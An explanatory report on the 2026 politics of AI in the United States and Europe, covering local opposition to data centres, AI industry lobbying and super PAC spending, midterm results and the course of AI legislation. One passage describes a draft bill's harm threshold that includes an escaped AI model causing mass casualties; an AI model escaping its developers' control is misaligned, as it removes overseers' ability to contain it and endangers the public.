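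Gallup's figures cast some doubt on the idea that bills mattered most. Among people worried about the availability and cost of energy, 73 percent opposed a data centre, compared with 65 percent of those who were not worried, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 26 points for worry about the environment. Bills may have become more important between the spring and November, or people may mention them because they are an easy reason to give a pollster.

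Distrust was also part of the opposition. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited data centres. Wilmington's residents overturned all four rezonings by about 80 percent even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. They may have wanted to rebuke the council or to keep the next developer out. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor interviewed in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), thinks the votes gave people a tangible way to fight back against technology companies' power.

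Koyama and colleagues looked for motives in 798 posts on the discussion site Reddit and more than 100,000 comments on them. An AI model sorted the posts, and those against data centres outnumbered those in favour by 2.6 to 1. Of the arguments against, 42.8 percent concerned the use of scarce resources and 34.2 percent concerned secrecy and disputes over where to build. But the researchers had instructed the model to label any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health as opposed. This makes resources look more important among opponents, because people who worried about water but were undecided about the data centre were counted as opponents too. The finding on secrecy is more useful because secrecy was not one of the concerns listed in the instruction.

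The clearest evidence that location matters is a Stockton University poll that asked New Jersey voters about data centres at three distances. It found that 40 percent opposed data centres in the country as a whole, 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed one in their own town. A person who fears losing control of AI has about as much reason to oppose a data centre in Texas as one down the road, so the extra 25 points must come mostly from local problems such as noise and traffic. But local problems don't explain all the opposition, since 40 percent opposed data centres even nationally. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) also reports that in August 51 percent of Americans called new data centres bad for the country.

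The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would make them say they did. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would accept only more than $1 million. Many people, then, would give up their objection for money, as they might with a nuisance. The median was higher in richer households, at $50,000 among those earning over $150,000. These answers don't rule out fear of AI, because someone who fears it but thinks the company will simply build elsewhere might as well take the money.

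General unease about AI also affects how people see data centres. People in the pollster Brent Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. According to Mills, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks broader anxieties about AI influence opinions of data centres, though Persily does not dismiss the complaints about water and bills. Ballots do not record whether voters objected for one of these reasons or both.

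### What behaviour can reveal about motives

The votes are strong evidence against the idea that comfort makes people generally passive. Residents of Wilmington have the same phones, streaming services and chatbots as people who have never signed a petition about superintelligence, yet they collected signatures, defeated their council and came back to vote after the developer had gone. The votes don't rule out a narrower claim, that comfort weakens people's response only to dangers that are distant or hard to imagine, but Anders's theory predicts a similar pattern without blaming comfort.

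Local opponents also had a better chance of success. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning was the township's only way to get a say over a planned data centre, and it passed with 53 percent of 627 ballots, a margin of about 40 votes. In a vote that small, one person who persuades her neighbours might decide the result, which changes Olson's calculation. No American can vote on whether a company trains a more powerful AI system. Low attendance at a protest against superintelligence could therefore reflect a sensible estimate of what the protest would achieve, as well as a lack of concern.

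Data centres face strong opposition while chatbots are widely used, which fits Winner's theory that people resist more when there is a visible decision to oppose. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of a visible decision, because chatbots help the people who use them, while data centres burden people who may get nothing from them. Lundry's results give the theory a little more support. In votes on specific projects, an average of 79 percent went against data centres, while procedural rules that never mentioned data centres got only 51 percent. Some of those rules also covered other kinds of development, so people may have opposed them for unrelated reasons.

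Ballot results also leave out places where residents tried to get a vote and failed, so counting only the contests that were held would make these places look passive. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

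To separate concern about local effects from fear of AI, researchers could describe the same building to one randomly chosen group of residents as an AI data centre and to another as an ordinary online storage facility, with identical water use, noise and impact on electricity bills. If opposition hardly differed, residents would be objecting mainly to the building. A large difference would mean that many were objecting to AI itself, and that a company could not win them over just by paying their electricity bills.

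## What AI companies spend and say to influence policy

The companies that build data centres stand to lose a great deal if people adopt AI more slowly. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had made more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by late October. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total about $740 billion, compared with roughly $410 billion in 2025.

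Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), although the whole American AI market brought in only about $41 billion in 2025. Investors are paying for future sales, so a rule that postponed those sales would hurt even a company that sells little today.

A rough formula for the cost of a delay is

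cost = value of idle equipment × (return investors expect + yearly loss of value) × length of delay in years

If a law left a tenth of the four companies' 2026 investment, or $74 billion, idle for three months, the delay would cost about $4.3 billion ($74 billion × 0.23 × 0.25). This assumes that investors expect 8 percent a year and that the equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year. A rule that covered only new models would probably cost less, because companies could use the same computers to run existing ones. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Donations of that size would recover their cost if they cut the chance of the $4.3 billion delay by about four percentage points. The donors and the four companies are mostly different,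 but the comparison shows how small political spending is next to spending on data centres.

### Lobbying

Eight of the largest technology companies spent a record $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One, reported by Raw Story. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent more than a year earlier. Meta spends the most. It spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), or about $1 for every $6,000 of its planned capital spending.

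These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, and much of Meta's lobbying concerns social media. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts only what lobbying firms earned from work on AI, which was almost $130 million in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered in Washington, worked on AI at least once that year. Their clients came from nearly every industry, so many of the lobbyists were presumably working for companies that use AI.

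The specialist AI companies spend less than Meta, but their spending is growing faster. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. The 23 percent increase implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason for the difference is double counting, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside firms, and those firms file reports too. Both counts show that spending is rising.

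Disclosure forms list the subjects of lobbying but not what the lobbyists wanted, so a company that wants a strict transparency law and one that wants none would fill in the form the same way. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter, OpenAI's lobbyists worked on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, while Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy.

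According to Issue One, Meta tried to amend a child safety bill to give the industry complete legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes an advertising campaign by Build American AI, an industry-backed group, for federal rules instead of state ones. Federal rules could be strict, but if Congress overrode state laws and then passed a weak national law, companies would face less regulation than before.

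Nobody keeps a national total for state lobbying, because each state has its own disclosure rules. But The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Meta-backed political committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state-level primaries alone, which shows that companies care about state politics.

### Research on regulatory capture

Researchers use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. The RAND study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying that changes nothing is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that companies had no part in.

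Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Only four experts brought up donations, but they were speaking more than a year before the first big AI super PAC. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.)

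Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs billions of dollars, because that cost keeps newcomers out anyway. Another expert thought industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence. If so, companies lose some of their power when they disagree in public, as they have since 2025.

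In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, from bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. But many items on the list are things companies do whether or not policy changes, such as "playing victim", which means complaining in public about unfair rules. Two people labelled each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they agreed on no mechanisms until they had discussed the article. Birhane and colleagues state that their results can't show whether any of this affected regulation.

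Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had picked out, but in only 3 percent of 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Ordinary news readers would seldom have read about it, which fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Two networks of super PACs supplied most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape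 as cash piles up*, 2026).

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Even with that restriction, Anthropic's money can indirectly support campaigns, because a group that uses it for research and lobbying can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

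The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost the race despite spending more, and Leading the Future won it without getting a friendlier member of Congress.

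Leading the Future became cautious after June. It had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future may also have wanted to keep a reserve because it can worry legislators long before the next election.

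### How their candidates did

White found in *Election results* that super PACs for AI and cryptocurrency, counted together, achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. A smaller share of their money, 72 percent, was on the winning side, because they lost some of the most expensive races. Across all outside money in the primaries, 54 percent backed the eventual nominee, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). A group can beat that average by persuading voters or by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway.

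Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost in November. The largest loss was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre plans than about the cost of living. No Democrat had won a Senate race in the state since 1998.

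The result is strong evidence that a few million dollars from the AI industry cannot rescue a candidate in a bad year, but much weaker evidence that the money, or AI, caused the defeat. Republican groups with no particular interest in AI did just as badly, according to PaidForPolitics' general election figures.

| Group | What it supports | Spent in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
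| Senate Leadership Fund | Republicans for the Senate | $345.1 million | 3% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republicans for the House | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democrats for the Senate | $281.5 million | 100% |
| House Majority PAC | Democrats for the House | $275.8 million | 91% |

The AI groups' $79 million, spent across 68 House and Senate seats, was also small compared with the roughly $3.2 billion that outside groups of every kind spent in the general election alone. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That was more than the industry's super PACs spent, and data centres were the subject voters most connected with AI.

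### Whether voters punished a record of favouring AI

Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost so far were boosters, and concluded that such lawmakers were the most likely to lose.

That conclusion requires knowing how many House Republicans were boosters in the first place, and the article does not give the share. Suppose the share is p and that losing had nothing to do with a member's record on AI. The chance of finding at least 13 boosters among 15 losers would then be

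105p¹³(1 − p)² + 15p¹⁴(1 − p) + p¹⁵

| Share of House Republicans who were boosters | Chance of 13 or more among 15 losers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

The finding would be striking if 60 percent of House Republicans were boosters, but unremarkable if 80 percent were. Newsweek reports that congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres, which it classes as leaning towards the boosters, while Democrats averaged 1.97. A high share of boosters among House Republicans is therefore plausible, but an average doesn't show how large that share is.

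The Senate results suggest the opposite. Newsweek writes that two of the five Republican senators who lost, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. Newsweek seems to have counted Graham as a third because of the money she received. By score alone, 15 of the 20 defeated Republicans in both chambers (75 percent) were boosters.

The national swing toward Democrats probably explains most of the defeats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Such a swing defeats Republicans who hold narrow seats, whatever they think about AI. Republicans backed by Public First also tended to lose, which is hard to explain if voters were singling out the industry's allies. A fair test would compare AI boosters with other Republicans who had won by similar margins last time, to see whether the boosters' margins fell more.

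Even that test could miss part of AI's effect. If anger about data centres turned voters against Republicans in general, every Republican would lose votes, including the sceptics, and comparing one Republican with another would not show the loss. The exit poll gives this some support, since data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. However, Republicans who opposed data centres mostly stayed with their party.

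### Intent and effect

Spending records are fairly good evidence of what a donor wants when the donor's stated aims match its choice of candidates. Leading the Future opposed state regulation of AI and spent millions against a candidate who had written such regulation. Its choice of candidates to support also suggests that party matters little to it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

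Many of the advertisements did not mention AI at all (The Nation, 2026). The industry would presumably have advertised its views on AI if it had thought they were popular. Leaving AI out gives voters one less reason to think about it, which is what a company would want under Culpepper's theory. A simpler explanation is that advertisers talk about whatever sways votes, and very few people base their vote on AI. In a survey of more than 6,000 people cited by Fortune (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance than any other.

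The spending records are incomplete. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two super PACs in Leading the Future's network hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies. Nonprofits such as Public First Action do not have to name their donors.

The money's effect on policy is much harder to detect than its purpose. A campaign finance researcher told The Texas Tribune that AI money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote", but spending reports don't show that effect. Most of the safe-seat candidates would have won without help, so the money probably bought goodwill more than seats. That goodwill might change a committee vote two years later, or it might have no effect.

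The effect of fear on legislators would be even harder to measure. A legislator who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores may drop an AI bill without leaving any record of it. U.S. Steel's reputation may have helped delay action on Gary's smoke in a similar way. Researchers could compare how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after the June primary, and check whether the number fell most among those facing a primary of their own.

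At least one legislator, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not frightened. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill he had written. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his June race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

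### Leaders and employees who want to slow down

AI companies do not all want the same thing, which complicates the claim that business incentives delay the response to AI. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

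Amodei (2026) set out the details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, to place evaluators inside the leading companies and to let the government block dangerous training runs. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

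The economist George Stigler made an argument similar to Sacks's in 1971, when he wrote that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Testing and paperwork cost a large company a small share of its income but could put a start-up out of business. One former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to catch up while they spend nothing more. The timing also fits this account, because two-thirds of Americans already wanted more regulation and companies that expect rules have good reason to help write them.

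There is also a good case that the alarm is sincere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown could reduce the value of the shares held by the people asking for it. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, because competitors could catch up while it waited. A leader would therefore have little reason to propose one to protect its position, though a company that was behind might benefit. If the cost of training already keeps newcomers out, as one of Wei and colleagues' experts thought, incumbents gain little from another barrier.

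The employees are hard to accuse of protecting incumbents, since they don't set their companies' strategy and many own shares that could lose value. But automated AI development would take over the work many of them do, so some may want to slow it to protect their jobs.

The two motives can also work together. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had support from Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and from bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. Amodei could likewise believe his warning and also run a company that would do well under the rules he proposes.

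Sacks's accusation is premature by Wei and colleagues' definition, because Congress has not passed the plan and nobody can yet say whether it would harm the public. Wei and colleagues also warn that people in the industry sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits their interests. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later financed Leading the Future.

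Companies' responses to rules that are expensive for them would be better evidence of their motives than their speeches. A company protecting itself should support licences and tests but resist amendments that cost it more than its competitors, while a truly alarmed company should accept those amendments. OpenAI's record is mixed so far. Its chief executive has supported a slowdown, but its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to pay for the largest campaign against strict regulation. Brockman's gifts were personal, and two people at one company can disagree, but a legislator who wanted to know what OpenAI would accept would have heard conflicting answers.

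## How AI law has followed or ignored public opinion

AI companies were already giving legislators conflicting advice in 2024, when California tried to regulate the most expensive AI models. Since then, governments in the United States and Europe have passed, weakened, postponed or dropped AI laws, while polls have mostly shown support for stricter rules. Public attention has varied much more than public opinion, which allows a rough check of whether companies did better when few people were paying attention.

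### California and New York

Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

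OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks after Wiener softened it. Newspapers across the country covered the debate, and more than 100 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter supporting the bill.

The results of polls on SB 1047 matched the positions of the groups that commissioned them. In a poll for the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, 77 percent of Californians supported making companies test AI models for safety risks. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent were against it. The Chamber's question included a warning about heavy fines for small start-ups, though few of them could have afforded a $100 million model. Californians probably wanted safety tests, but most can't have had a settled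 view of the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. In Lindblom's theory, that kind of economic presence gives business influence even before any lobbying.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about four minutes of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed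 European or federal standards as compliant.

In New York, Alex Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Their version prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Supporters cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. Technology companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewrite dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers.

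Companies therefore had more influence over how strict these laws were than over whether the two states passed any. Attention to AI was much higher by September 2026, and California did more. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Newsom signed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors, along with 13 child safety laws and seven on data centres' use of energy and water. Another new law stops employers from leaving decisions about discipline and firing to AI alone. Newsom also vetoed several bills that labour unions wanted.

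### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill of about 1,000 pages, by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said soon afterwards she hadn't known about the provision.

Many technology companies and investors wanted a single national set of rules, though Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued publicly against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Once the provision became news, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Voters opposed it by about three to one in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which was campaigning against it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

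Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress left the proposal out of its annual defence bill. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, which is described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel a state law.

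The order's supporters may not need to win that argument. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with a version based on notifying people. The privacy group said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

In Congress, meanwhile, proposals to override state laws kept shrinking.

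| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget bill in the House | Most AI laws, for ten years |
| June 2026 | Draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan | State laws, for three years |
| July 2026 | Their FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

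A safety group had already complained that the June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. AI rose in Navigator's list of public priorities over the same period, a sequence Culpepper would predict. But Trahan published the last version after her party won the election, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

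### Washington in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the public and several of the largest AI companies largely agreed that AI development should be slowed, but the federal government declined to slow it. On September 25, 13 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces".

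In July, large majorities in both parties wanted a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). On September 16, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The executive order unveiled with the accord replaced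 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A senator can ask to pass a bill without a vote, but a single objection stops it. *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) describes how one Republican stopped another's bill this way. A separate Senate draft would have given AI firms a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

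One episode in October 2026 comes close to an experiment, because the same proposal was first private and then public. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic had sent a confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices. The bill would have let the government ask a court to block a model only if disaster was imminent, meaning that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. It would also have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

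Politico published Anthropic's draft AI bill on October 16. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models even harder to stop. Anthropic then said it would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The company may have expected to revise a discussion draft anyway, but it announced these changes only after outsiders had read it.

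### What has changed since the election

Congress had still passed no general law on the most capable models by early December, but the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

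| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

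The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law, but that is poor evidence that Congress ignores the public, because in a Quinnipiac poll, more Americans wanted AI development to slow down than to stop.

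Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau, Frame and colleagues judge that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, based on an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). People tend to exaggerate how much an issue affected their vote when a pollster names it, but legislators may act on the figure anyway.

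A majority in Congress is not enough to pass a law that the president opposes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects Trump's possible veto to keep regulation light. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also first need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, for which Democrats would need four Republicans.

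Democrats also disagree about procedure. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. Lindblom would expect a loss like that to make the new majority more cautious.

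States may act on AI before the federal government does. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30. Marwick (2026) notes in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres. Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, won a seat in Congress.

Even the White House has tightened oversight a little. Its new AI task force told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, so Trump's refusal to slow development doesn't rule out all oversight.

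### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" ones, including hiring and credit decisions. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. They got most of it for high-risk uses. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and member governments gave final approval on June 29, five weeks before the high-risk rules were due to begin (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved back 16 months to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act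 Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026), and the deadline for other high-risk systems moved to August 2028.

Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 despite the companies' request for a pause, and a rule that people must be told when they are dealing with AI began on time in August 2026. The changes also tightened the law in one place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

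It is hard to say what Europeans thought of the delay. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84 percent said that AI at work needed careful management, but this does not show when they wanted the rules to take effect. Few people were following the law anyway. Most Germans had not heard of it even in 2023, when it was still being planned and was more in the news.

European officials defended the changes as simplifying the rules and helping competitiveness. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time. There was also a practical reason to wait, since the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

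Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers expected to publish a bill that year, then postponed it. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. They later planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but it has also stalled. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier.

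Britain still has no AI law, though its AI industry is smaller than that of the United States. A government that wants foreign companies to invest can defer to them as much as one that already has them, so business power can delay a law even in a country with a smaller industry.

### How three governments handled public comments

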